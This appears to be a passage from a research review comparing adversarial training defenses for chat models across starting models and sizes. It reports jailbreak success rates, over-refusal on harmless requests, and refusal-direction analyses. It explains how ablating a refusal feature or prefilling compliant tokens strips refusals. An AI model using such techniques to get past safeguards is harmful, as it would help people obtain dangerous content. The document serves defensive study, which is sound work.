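Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with several values of $\beta$. Smaller values made the model harder to attack and less useful, which supports the view that lowering $\beta$ raises the target.

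### CAT and CAPO on three starting models

Zhang and colleagues retrained both methods on three models as baselines for WARDEN. The average ASR covers the same four attacks as before.

| Starting model | Direct ASR before training | Direct ASR, CAT / CAPO | Average ASR, CAT / CAPO | Harmless requests answered, CAT / CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 82.5% | 2.5% / 25% | 7.5% / 22.6% | 90% / 97.5% |
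| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 80% | 2.5% / 67.5% | 10% / 44.1% | 100% / 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.5% | 2.5% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | 97.5% / 85% |

As predicted, CAT did better on average on the two models that answer most harmful requests, and CAPO did better on the one that refuses them. The clearest case is Mistral-Instruct, which still answered 27 of 40 undisguised harmful requests after CAPO but only one after CAT. Failure on undisguised requests would be expected if CAPO's target still favored the harmful reply.

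Zephyr fits less well, because it answered about as many direct requests as Mistral-Instruct before training but far fewer after CAPO. The two models could still differ in how much more likely a harmful reply was than a refusal, because the ASR only measures whether a reply is harmful.

Adding WARDEN to CAPO also casts doubt on the assumption that training reached its targets. WARDEN reweights the training examples without changing their targets. If CAPO had reached every target, all the losses would have been zero and reweighting could not have helped. Yet the version that recalculates $\lambda$ at each step reduced the average ASR from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-Instruct and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr. Some of CAPO's remaining vulnerability was therefore probably due to incomplete training, not low targets.

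The strongest evidence against the derivation as a full explanation comes from the original CAPO results, which are much better on the same two models:

| Starting model and measure | Xhonneux and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, GCG ASR | 20% | 55% |
| Mistral-Instruct, AutoDAN ASR | 0% | 25% |
| Mistral-Instruct, harmless requests answered | 64% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr, GCG ASR | 0% | 22.5% |
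| Zephyr, AutoDAN ASR | 0% | 30% |
| Zephyr, harmless requests answered | 72.5% | 97.5% |

The original results come from a chart. A table in the same paper has a "CAPO" row for Zephyr with a GCG ASR of 5%, but its usefulness scores match the chart's scores for CAT, so the row is probably mislabeled. The original paper reports a PAIR ASR of 7.5% for CAPO on Mistral-Instruct, far lower than CAT's 77.5%, so CAPO can evidently be effective even on a weak starting model.

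A difference in $\beta$ could reconcile the two papers. The original CAPO models were both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests, which is what a smaller $\beta$ would produce. But the original paper has the placeholder "X" instead of a value of $\beta$ for Mistral-Instruct and gives no value for Zephyr, so readers can't check whether Zhang and colleagues used the same values.

The published results therefore can't separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of $\beta$. One could test the derivation by training Mistral-Instruct and Llama-2-chat with CAPO at several values of $\beta$ and recording the margins before and after. If the derivation is correct, Mistral-Instruct should need a smaller $\beta$ than Llama-2-chat to reach the same ASR under direct requests.

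### Training without attacks

More practice at refusing doesn't seem to be enough to make Gemma or Phi-3 much more robust, since CAPO without attacks barely changed their GCG ASR. Xhonneux and colleagues also trained both models without attacks using negative preference optimization, which lowers the probability of unwanted replies. The GCG ASR didn't change on Gemma and fell by 2.5 points on Phi-3.

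The margins help explain this. Without an attack, $\hat x$ is the same as $x$, so CAPO only has to raise the clean margin by 2, which may not help if GCG can lower the margin by much more. Even a crude attack during training made a large difference. With one gradient step instead of ten, CAPO reduced Gemma's GCG ASR by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the full version.

The result might not hold for a starting model with little safety tuning. When Xhonneux and colleagues phrased harmful requests politely, undefended Gemma answered 5% of them and Phi-3 25%, compared with 42.5% for Mistral-Instruct and 52.5% for Zephyr. Zephyr therefore has much more to learn from refusal training without attacks. Such training might lower its ASR on direct requests a lot and its GCG ASR very little, as with Meade and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-2, but the ablation didn't include Zephyr.

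### Over-refusal before and after training

A model that refuses harmless requests after robustness training may have refused many of them before. To measure what the training added, a researcher has to subtract the starting model's refusal rate. The 40 harmless requests in the CAT paper are too easy to reveal much over-refusal in the five starting models, all of which answered at least 97.5% of them.

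XSTest is harder, because many of its harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran it on two undefended models and on several trained versions of them:

| Starting model | Method | XSTest requests not answered, before → after | Points added | Worst-case ASR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 16% → 50% | 34 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 16% → 68.8% | 52.8 | 14% |
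| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 20% → 57.6% | 37.6 | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 20% → 47.2% | 27.2 | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 20% → 20.8% | 0.8 | 98% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 20% → 56% | 36 | 8% |

After training with circuit breakers, Llama-3 failed to answer about a fifth of the harmless requests, but nearly all of these failures were inherited from the model as it was before that training. With DAT, about a third of the failures were inherited. Circuit breakers added few failures but gave little protection against this set of attacks, at least one of which still worked on 98% of harmful requests.

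The inherited share of refusals also varies by topic. Before robustness training, Qwen2.5-14B refused 72% of the questions about fictional characters' private information, and DAT raised this to 88%. For requests to define a term, refusals rose from zero to 76%, so none of these refusals were inherited. Each topic has only 25 requests, but these differences are large.

A penalty for departing from the original model limits new refusals but can also preserve old ones. In ASD, the penalty keeps the trained model's replies to ordinary requests close to the teacher's. After one round of training, Llama-3 complied with 75.6% of XSTest requests with the penalty and none without it. But if the original model wrongly refuses some type of ordinary request, the penalty makes training less likely to correct the mistake.

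Attack strength during training may also affect how often models refuse harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues asked their models 5,700 general-knowledge questions using the chat template. Undefended Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr refused none. After CAT, Mistral-Instruct refused 20 and Zephyr refused 217. Zephyr's larger attack radius or its earlier tuning could explain this difference.

### Whether training strengthens existing refusals

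Earlier safety tuning should help robustness training if that training strengthens refusals the model already has, but it may matter less if the training builds a new response to harmful requests. Research on how models represent refusal offers some evidence about which of these happens.

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (ReFAT), start from the "refusal feature". At each layer, this is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones:

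$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the request. They tested GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks on three models. Successful attacks tended to move the activations in the direction opposite to $r$, making harmful requests look more like harmless ones inside the model. When the researchers restored the feature to its value before the attack, the attacks' success rates fell sharply.

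In ReFAT, they use this finding to replace the usual search for an attack. With $\hat r$ as the unit vector in the direction of $r$, they change the activation on a harmful request to

$$h'(x)=h(x)-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h(x)+\bar r_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the last term is the average component along $\hat r$ for harmless requests. They then train the model to refuse anyway, recalculating the feature from new samples of requests as training proceeds. The existing refusal feature supplies the attack, but the aim is to build something new, since the model has to learn to recognize harm without its clearest signal.

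The strength of ReFAT's attack, which removes the refusal feature, depends on the starting model. If a model's refusals rely heavily on this feature, removing it should be a strong attack. A weakly tuned model may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still answer both. Removing the feature from such a model would probably change little, and the training would mainly teach it to start refusing harmful requests.

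*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that ReFAT treats all feature dimensions as equally important. The paper's version removes only the dimensions in which harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently. It also derives its attack from the model's existing representations.

Training can also change how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas and Petrova (2025) compared latent adversarial training (LAT) on Llama-2-7B with ordinary safety fine-tuning and with training on embedding attacks. LAT made the representation more concentrated. The LAT model was more robust than the comparison models when the researchers removed refusal directions taken from other models, but more vulnerable when they removed its own.

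Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for different categories of requests that a model should decline. It adds and removes these directions to test whether they are relevant to refusal, but does not claim to show that refusal works through them. Removing one direction may therefore leave other parts of a model's refusal behavior intact.

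The probabilities of different refusals give more direct evidence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured how training changed the average log-probability per token of a fixed set of replies to plain harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT raised this average by 4.0 for the refusal in its training data, "Sorry, I can't do that.", but lowered it by 45.5 for generic refusals. In 100,000 replies to harmful requests, the undefended model almost never repeated itself, while 99.7% of the DAT model's replies were identical. DAT had largely replaced Qwen's existing refusals with the one it was trained on.

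The new refusals were also shallow. When the researchers began the DAT model's response with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, its direct refusals disappeared. It usually continued with broken text, and sometimes with a harmful answer. ASD raised the scores of every refusal type they tested by 0.8 to 1.6, and the ASD model still refused in a substantial share of cases after the same opening.

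ASD's results also depended on how the starting model refused requests. The researchers applied ASD to undefended Qwen2.5-14B and to the released DAT version of the same model. After ASD, the model that started undefended gave varied refusals, and nearly all of those on XSTest were indirect. The DAT model kept its stock refusal sentence, which made up 99.9% of its replies to harmful requests. It was also more robust, with a worst-case ASR of 1% after two rounds of ASD, compared with 14% after five rounds for the model that started undefended.

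## The effect of model size

The starting models discussed so far range from about 2 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models might resist attacks better before any robustness training. They might also gain more from adversarial training, and the best training method might depend on model size. Many studies measure how robust models of different sizes are before this training. Far fewer adversarially train several sizes of the same model, and those that do seldom compare methods.

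### Whether larger models start out more robust

In HarmBench (2024), Mazeika and colleagues compared six model families, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, under four attacks. A family is a set of models that one developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. ASR was very stable within families and differed widely between them. They found no correlation between size and robustness within families, although earlier work had suggested that larger models would be harder to attack. For example, GCG's ASR was 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-chat and 30.2% on the 13B version, but more than twice as high on Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, which are also 7B models.

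Family is a better predictor than size because models in a family usually share most of their training data and safety tuning. Developers generally teach refusal in much the same way to every size they release, so switching families changes that training much more than switching sizes does.

Requests for copyrighted text were an exception, with a higher ASR on the largest models. An attack using these requests succeeds only if the reply contains the protected text, while a clear attempt is enough for other requests. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that smaller models tried to comply but couldn't reproduce the text. Including copyright requests can therefore make small models look safer than they are. Dékány and colleagues left these requests out because 7B and 8B models often struggle with them.

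Later results conflict. In *SoK* (2025), a study of GPT and DeepSeek models, GCG's ASR was 33.4% on a 1.5B model and 55.3% on a 32B one. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to have a lower ASR, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With so few models, this could be chance (p = 0.12), and family again mattered more than size in some comparisons. For example, a 3B Llama model had an ASR of 30.8%, half that of a 7B Mistral model. In *JailBound* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B had a higher ASR than both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models tested.

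The choice of attack may explain some of these differences. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attacks became much less successful once the target was more capable than the attacker. A study that always uses the same model to write its PAIR or TAP prompts may therefore find larger targets more robust only because the attacker is too weak for them.

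Larger models can also look more robust when robustness is measured by the computation an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that GCG needed 19.8 times as much computation to break Qwen2.5-7B as Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the template attack needed only 2.7 times as much. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each attempt takes roughly 14 times as much computation. Most of the increase for GCG therefore probably comes from running a bigger model. If the template attack's computation per attempt grows at a similar rate, it broke the larger model in fewer attempts.

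The most systematic test of size comes from researchers at the research organization FAR.AI, who published it first as a workshop paper, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zajac and colleagues, 2024), and then in expanded form as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025). Most of their experiments use Pythia, a family of pretrained models that all learned from the same text by the same procedure, so size is nearly the only difference between them. The researchers turned each model into a classifier and measured how often adding a string of tokens changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

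When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, GCG's attack success rate was nearly 100% for the smallest Pythia model and under 20% for the largest. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. In the workshop paper, Howe and colleagues also varied the random seed and used different checkpoints from late in pretraining. These choices changed robustness at least as much as a tenfold change in size did.

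The final version adds one test of open-ended refusal, which ran GCG attacks on Qwen2.5-Instruct models from 0.5B to 14B. ASR fell steadily as size increased. HarmBench's comparison of families started at 7B, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with this one. Without an attack, the smallest Qwen model refused only about 56% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the 14B model. Very small models may not learn refusal reliably, in which case size would matter most below about 7B.

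### Whether larger models gain more from adversarial training

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked the current model, added the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. The two versions of the study describe the effect of size differently:

| | Workshop paper (2024) | Final version (2025) |
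|---|---|---|
| Models trained adversarially | Pythia, 7.6M to 909M | Pythia, 7.6M to 11.6B; Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |
| Classification tasks in the study | Spam, film reviews, matching passwords, word length | The same, plus choosing the more helpful or more harmless of two conversations |
| Attacks in the study | Random tokens, GCG | Random tokens, GCG, BEAST |
| Rounds of GCG training | Up to 30 for every size | From 60 for the smallest Pythia model to 5 for the largest |
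| Conclusion | Larger models "respond substantially better" | Large and small models "benefit proportionally" |

BEAST builds up a suffix one token at a time, without using the target's gradients.

An invented example shows how both conclusions can be right. Suppose each round of training halves a model's ASR, and a small model starts at 80% and a large one at 40%. After three rounds, the small model is at 10% and the large one at 5%. The large model has the lower ASR throughout and reaches 5% a round sooner, so it appears to respond better, even though both models have lost the same share of their original ASR. In the final version, Howe and colleagues similarly report that larger models with an initial advantage keep it but don't increase it.

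The workshop paper may have hidden some of that starting advantage, because its 30-step GCG attack succeeded against undefended models nearly 100% of the time. When the attack success rate starts near 100% for every model, differences in robustness show up only after training begins and can be mistaken for differences in how well the training works. The final version also covers larger models and strengthens the attack as training proceeds, so the high starting rates may not be the only reason for the change.

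Whether size helps also depends on whether researchers compare models by training rounds or by computation. A round takes about ten times as much computation on a model with ten times as many parameters. In the workshop paper, a 17.6M model was more robust after eight rounds than a 44.7M model after four, and took slightly less computation to train. In the final version, larger models likewise need fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given ASR. Training time also rose with size in CAT, where Dékány and colleagues needed 5 hours 40 minutes for 760 steps on Qwen2.5-14B and twice as long for the 32B model on the same hardware.

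Howe and colleagues still conclude in the final version that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow, but this conclusion is about how much computation attackers spend relative to defenders. At every size, an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own. The attacker's advantage shrank in larger models, and they suggest that defense could eventually require less computation than attack if this continues.

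Larger models were not always better at resisting unfamiliar attacks. After training on suffixes, they resisted strings inserted near the end of the prompt better than small models did, but no size reliably resisted strings placed at the beginning. In the workshop version of the paper, training on random tokens protected models with more than 100 million parameters against GCG much better than smaller ones. But in the final version, which used a far longer random search in training, the smaller models benefited more.

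All of these adversarially trained models were classifiers. Even the task of choosing the more harmless conversation tests how well a model judges other replies, and doesn't require it to refuse anything. The training also used text attacks, whereas CAT and MixAT perturb embeddings. So the study is strong evidence that size need not increase the benefit of adversarial training, but only indirect evidence about chat models trained to refuse.

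*TERM* (2026) provides some evidence from chat models, although it tests a defense that adjusts internal activations rather than adversarial training. The paper scores models by the percentage of attacks they resist minus their over-refusal rate. The defense raised this score from 32.0 to 74.9 on Qwen3-1.7B, from 62.0 to 64.5 on the 8B model, and from 78.0 to 82.1 on the 32B model. The 1.7B model improved the most, as one would expect, since it had the most room to improve. But the 8B model improved less than the 32B model despite having more room to improve, so neither size nor starting score fully predicts the gain.

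### Whether size changes which method wins

The closest available test of the effect of size is Dékány and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, two models from the same family trained with the same three methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with the 14B model first in each cell.

| Attack | No robustness training | CAT | PAP-AT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
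| Direct | 15 / 10 | 2.5 / 0 | 5 / 17.5 | 0 / 0 |
| PAP | 57.5 / 60 | 30 / 27.5 | 10 / 35 | 0 / 0 |
| TAP | 75 / 87.5 | 62.5 / 40 | 27.5 / 80 | 5 / 0 |
| PAIR | 82.5 / 97.5 | 72.5 / 65 | 50 / 92.5 | 7.5 / 2.5 |
| AutoDAN | 37.5 / 17.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 0 |
| GCG | 70 / 70 | 5 / 12.5 | 67.5 / 80 | 5 / 7.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | 100 / 100 | 2.5 / 0 | 2.5 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Worst case | 100 / 100 | 92.5 / 82.5 | 85 / 100 | 15 / 7.5 |

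MixAT has the lowest worst-case ASR at both sizes, 70 points below the next-best method on the 14B model and 75 points below on the 32B model. PAP-AT's ASR is 7.5 points lower than CAT's on the 14B model but 17.5 points higher on the 32B model.

Most of the changes in worst-case ASR between the two sizes are too small to interpret. CAT's fall from 92.5% to 82.5% amounts to four requests out of 40, and MixAT's fall from 15% to 7.5% to three. Worst-case ASR varied more than this when Dékány and colleagues repeatedly attacked one CAT version of Zephyr, with results of 70%, 40% and 55%. PAP-AT's lead over CAT on the 14B model is only three requests, so the apparent change in their ranking may not be real.

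PAP-AT's failure on the 32B model is much too large to attribute to the attacks. Human jailbreaks succeeded on 1 of 40 requests against the 14B version and on all 40 against the 32B version. Even PAP, the attack that PAP-AT trains on, succeeded more often on the larger model. The 32B model also answered 92% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 71.6% for the 14B model, which suggests that PAP-AT changed its behavior less.

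Model size is one possible reason for the failure. Dékány and colleagues gave both models 300 steps of PAP-AT, and a larger model may need more steps or different settings. But MixAT also used 300 steps and worked well on the 32B model. PAP-AT also left Mistral-7B with a 100% ASR under human jailbreaks, so this kind of failure isn't confined to large models. The failure could also have come from an unlucky training run. They repeated training with different seeds only for MixAT on Zephyr, where the worst-case ASR was 12.5% every time, so the variation between PAP-AT runs is unknown.

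Testing a method at two model sizes can show that its lead isn't limited to one of them, and MixAT's lead is large enough to show this. It can also disprove a claim that a method works at every size. But it can't establish a trend, because a straight line fits any two results. In *JailBound*, the 14B Qwen2.5 model was the most vulnerable, so robustness would appear to fall with size if that model were compared only with a smaller one, and to rise if it were compared only with a larger one.

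### Size and generation

Comparisons between model families are even less informative about size. When Dékány and colleagues retrained CAT on Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the worst-case ASR was 67.5% for Zephyr and 92.5% for Qwen. CAT did worse on the larger model, but size may not be the reason, because the two models also differ in pretraining data, safety tuning and generation (Zephyr dates from 2023, Qwen from 2024). Hu and colleagues' tests of DAT have the same problem, since their only starting models were Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B.

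A model's generation matters partly because developers keep changing the training data. Howe and colleagues note that larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and suspect that this gave its small models some of the larger ones' robustness on simple tasks. A small recent model may therefore be more robust on such tasks than an older model of the same size.

Dékány and colleagues' other CAT results also count against size as the explanation for the gap between Zephyr and Qwen2.5-14B. The worst-case ASR after CAT was 82.5% for both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, although the Qwen model is four times as large. For Mistral-7B-Instruct it was 95%, which is 27.5 points higher than for Zephyr, although the two are the same size and share a pretrained model. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between Zephyr and Qwen2.5-14B.

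## Whether method rankings hold across starting models

Changing the starting model can raise a method's ASR by tens of points without changing which method is best, because the other methods' ASRs may rise too. Someone choosing a training method mostly needs to know the ranking, and a ranking from one starting model helps them only if it also holds for the model they use.

### Leads that change size and leads that reverse

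In this invented example, three methods are applied to two starting models:

| ASR after training | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 5% |
| Method B | 30% | 45% |
| Method C | 50% | 40% |

A beats B on both models, though its lead grows from 20 points to 40. B beats C on Model 1 but loses to it on Model 2, which is a rank reversal. Rank agreement is the share of method pairs that come in the same order on both models, here two out of three, or 67%. Two random orders agree on half of the pairs on average, so a rank agreement near 50% means the ranking on one model does not help predict the ranking on the other. Without ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is twice the rank agreement, minus one.

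The size of a lead depends on whether it is measured in points or log-odds, but the order doesn't, because the lower of two ASRs is lower on both scales. However, rank agreement treats a swap between methods one request apart the same as a swap between methods 50 points apart. CAT did better than CAPO on Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct but worse on Llama-2-chat, with gaps of 11 to 34 points.

### MixAT, CAT, LAT and PAP-AT

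Dékány and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons of methods across starting models. They used the same 40 HarmBench requests and seven attacks throughout, and retrained CAT and LAT from public code. Each cell gives the worst-case ASR and, in brackets, the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered, both in percent.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
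|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 67.5 (50) | 82.5 (48) | 92.5 (52) | 95 (69) | 82.5 (73) |
| LAT | 97.5 (93) | 67.5 (84) | 75 (79) | – | – |
| PAP-AT | 77.5 (94) | 70 (84) | 85 (72) | 100 (85) | 67.5 (92) |
| MixAT | 15 (74) | 25 (40) | 15 (40) | 52.5 (55) | 12.5 (59) |

MixAT has the lowest worst-case ASR on all five models, and also on Qwen2.5-32B. Its lead over CAT ranges from 42.5 points on Mistral to 77.5 on Qwen2.5-14B.

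MixAT ranks first on both Zephyr and Llama-3, but the other three methods rank in opposite orders. CAT is second on Zephyr and last on Llama-3, and LAT is the reverse. The rank agreement between the two models is 50%, all of it due to MixAT's first place. The rankings on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, however, are identical.

The worst-case ranking of PAP-AT and CAT also changes with the starting model. CAT has the lower worst-case ASR on Zephyr and Mistral, and PAP-AT has the lower one on the other three models. But their order under most individual attacks is the same on all five models. PAP-AT resists PAP, TAP and PAIR better, and CAT resists direct requests and GCG better. Each method has the same kind of weakness on Zephyr and Llama-3, but its size changes enough to reverse the worst-case ranking. On Zephyr, PAIR breaks 55% of requests after CAT, and human jailbreaks break 57.5% after PAP-AT.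 On Llama-3, PAIR breaks 70% after CAT, and human jailbreaks break 40% after PAP-AT.

The order of CAT and LAT under individual attacks also changes with the starting model. On Zephyr, CAT has the lower ASR under all seven attacks. On Llama-3, LAT's ASR is 27.5 points lower under TAP and 32.5 points lower under PAIR, while CAT's is lower under human jailbreaks, GCG and direct requests, the last by one request. Averaged over the seven attacks, ASR on Zephyr is 17.1% for CAT and 57.9% for LAT, but the two methods tie at 22.9% on Llama-3.

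### Whether chance could explain the reversal

The worst-case results for CAT and LAT on Zephyr and Llama-3 are four proportions out of 40:

| Starting model | Broken after CAT | Broken after LAT | CAT minus LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 27 of 40 | 39 of 40 | −30 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 33 of 40 | 27 of 40 | +15 points |

The gap between the methods moves by 45 points from one model to the other. If the four results are independent, the variance of this change is the sum of their variances, $p(1-p)/40$ each:

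$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{0.0055+0.0006+0.0036+0.0055}\approx 0.123.$$

The change is therefore about 3.7 standard errors. This approximation is poor for a proportion as close to 1 as 39 out of 40, so it is worth repeating the test in log-odds. The difference in log-odds between CAT and LAT is

$$\ln\frac{27}{13}-\ln\frac{39}{1}=-2.93$$

on Zephyr and

$$\ln\frac{33}{7}-\ln\frac{27}{13}=0.82$$

on Llama-3, a change of 3.75. The variance is the sum of one over each of the eight counts, which is 1.43, so the standard error is 1.19 and $z$ is about 3.1. Chance alone would produce a change this large about twice in 1,000 tries.

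This change in the gap is evidence of effect modification, but a rank reversal also requires each method to be better on one of the models. CAT's 30-point lead on Zephyr is 3.8 standard errors from zero, but LAT's 15-point lead on Llama-3 is only 1.6. If the two methods were equally good on Llama-3, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. LAT's advantage is more credible because it also leads by 17.5 points on Qwen2.5-14B, which brings its average lead on the two models to 16 points, or 2.6 standard errors.

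These calculations assume that each of the four tests used an independent set of requests, but all four used the same 40. If some requests are easier to break on every model, the results are correlated and the true standard error is probably a little smaller, which would strengthen the case for a real difference.

The assumption about randomness in the attacks matters more. In Dékány and colleagues' three repeated attacks on the released CAT version of Zephyr, the worst-case ASR had a standard deviation of 15 points, about twice what the formula gives. If CAT on both models and LAT on Llama-3 all varied this much, the standard error of the change would be about 26 points, and the 45-point change would be only 1.7 standard errors. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but they show that the simple test could greatly understate the uncertainty.

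Each result also comes from one training run. Dékány and colleagues trained another CAT version of Zephyr without 4-bit quantization. When both versions were tested in 4-bit form, this one had a worst-case ASR of 87.5%, compared with 67.5% for the default. One training setting therefore moved CAT's result by 20 points, more than LAT's lead on either Llama-3 or Qwen2.5-14B.

Finally, the test does not account for the fact that this pair was chosen because it looked striking. Four methods and three starting models give six pairs of methods and three pairs of models, or 18 possible comparisons. A standard, cautious correction is to multiply the probability by 18, which raises it to about 3%. The reversal is still unlikely to be due only to which requests were sampled, but the evidence is weaker than a $z$ of 3.1 suggests.

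### Tuning and over-refusal as rival explanations

Even if the reversal is real, it may come from how LAT was tuned rather than from the starting models. Sheshadri and colleagues developed LAT on Llama-2-chat and Llama-3-Instruct, so its published settings may suit Llama models but not Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues found no released LAT version of Zephyr, so they trained their own. They report that LAT was difficult to tune on Zephyr because making the model more robust noticeably reduced its compliance and its scores on science questions.

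The results include two LAT versions of Zephyr. The table above uses the one that limits changes from the starting model's predictions, as the released Llama-3 version does. The other uses supervised training to preserve usefulness, and its worst-case ASR is 52.5%, lower than CAT's 67.5%. With this version, LAT beats CAT on all three models and the reversal disappears. But this version is badly damaged. It scores 22.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, and it answers only 45% of the 40 simple harmless requests. Neither version is a fair example of well-tuned LAT on Zephyr.

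Tuning made a large difference on Llama-3 as well. The LAT checkpoint that Sheshadri and colleagues released has a worst-case ASR of 40%. Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce that robustness with the public code, and the version they trained has an ASR of 67.5%. This 27.5-point difference between two LAT models with the same starting model is nearly as large as CAT's lead over LAT on Zephyr. With the released model, LAT's advantage over CAT on Llama-3 is much clearer (42.5 points, or 4.3 standard errors). MixAT's first place is also less secure, because attacks succeed on only six fewer requests against MixAT (an ASR of 25%) than against the released LAT model, and MixAT answers fewer of the XSTest requests, 40% against 64%.

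Over-refusal complicates the comparison on Zephyr, where LAT answered 93% of XSTest's requests and CAT 50%. The two methods ended up at different points on the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and a LAT model trained to refuse as often as CAT might have a much lower ASR. Over-refusal doesn't explain LAT's lower worst-case ASR on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, because LAT also had higher compliance than CAT on those models.

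Comparing methods at the same level of compliance would settle this, and Dékány and colleagues used a technique that makes it fairly easy. Their training leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and stores everything it learns in an added product of two small matrices, $AB$. After training, they multiplied this addition by a constant:

$$W=W_0+\lambda AB.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the starting model, and values above 1 exaggerate the effect of the training. They varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 for the CAT and MixAT versions of Zephyr. Increasing $\lambda$ lowered the ASR of both and eventually made them refuse too much. MixAT's ASR fell faster, and its usefulness was similar or higher at every value. A more cautious setting therefore doesn't fully explain MixAT's lead over CAT on Zephyr. They did not repeat this for LAT or for other starting models. On the other four models in the table,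 the share of XSTest requests MixAT answered was 8 to 14 points lower than CAT's, which may account for some of its lead.

MixAT also had an advantage in tuning, because Dékány and colleagues made most of their design choices on Zephyr. Yet its lead over CAT is larger on Llama-3, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1 than on Zephyr. Its robustness on Zephyr also held across the settings tested. The worst-case ASR stayed between 5% and 22.5% across ten values for the share of paraphrased prompts in training, and rose to at most 32.5% when the strength or number of steps of the embedding attack changed. CAT trained on MixAT's shorter schedule had a worst-case ASR of 75%.

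The order of MixAT and DualAT, a close variant, is much more sensitive. DualAT uses paraphrases and embedding attacks in separate training examples. On Zephyr, MixAT had the lower worst-case ASR when half of the training examples were paraphrases (15% against 22.5% for DualAT), but DualAT had the lower rate when 70% were paraphrases (15% against 20% for MixAT). Changing a single training setting can therefore reverse a lead this small, even when the starting model stays the same.

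Other comparisons give the new method a similar advantage. Zhang and colleagues selected WARDEN's settings for each starting model but left the baselines at their published settings. With the learned $\lambda$, WARDEN gains only 3 to 6 points over CAT, so the extra selection could account for a meaningful part of the difference.

### DAT and a stronger attack

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with CAT and with a version of MixAT that also trains on some GCG suffixes (MixAT+GCG). They ran five attacks, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench. The table gives ASRs in percent, with Llama-3-8B first in each cell and Qwen2.5-14B second.

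| Attack | CAT | MixAT+GCG | DAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4 / 9 | 4 / 5 | 8 / 5 |
| PAIR | 13 / 14 | 3 / 2 | 8 / 0 |
| Best-of-N | 0 / 11 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Direct, 1,000 samples | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| Inpainting | 88 / 92 | 77 / 75 | 32 / 14 |
| Worst case | 88 / 93 | 77 / 75 | 36 / 18 |

The three methods rank in the same worst-case order on both models. DAT leads MixAT+GCG by 41 and 57 points, far more than chance would explain with 100 requests. MixAT+GCG leads CAT by 11 and 18 points, or about 2 and 3.6 standard errors. On Llama-3, all three methods answered about 46% of XSTest's harmless requests, so differences in over-refusal can't explain the order there. On Qwen2.5-14B, CAT answered 54%, DAT 46% and MixAT+GCG 39%.

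Hu and colleagues report tuning the settings on CAT and then transferring them to DAT, which should favor CAT if anything. But the settings they list aren't identical. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the embedding attack took 40 steps in DAT and 20 in CAT. They used the MixAT+GCG models that Dékány and colleagues had released rather than retraining them.

In Dékány and colleagues' tests, the worst-case ASRs of those released models were 15% on Llama-3 and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B, far below the 77% and 75% here. Nearly all of the increase comes from inpainting, which they did not use and which tries 1,024 prompts for each request. Without inpainting, the worst-case ASR would be at most 10% for MixAT+GCG on Llama-3 and 7% on Qwen2.5-14B, because a worst-case ASR can't exceed the sum of the ASRs it combines.

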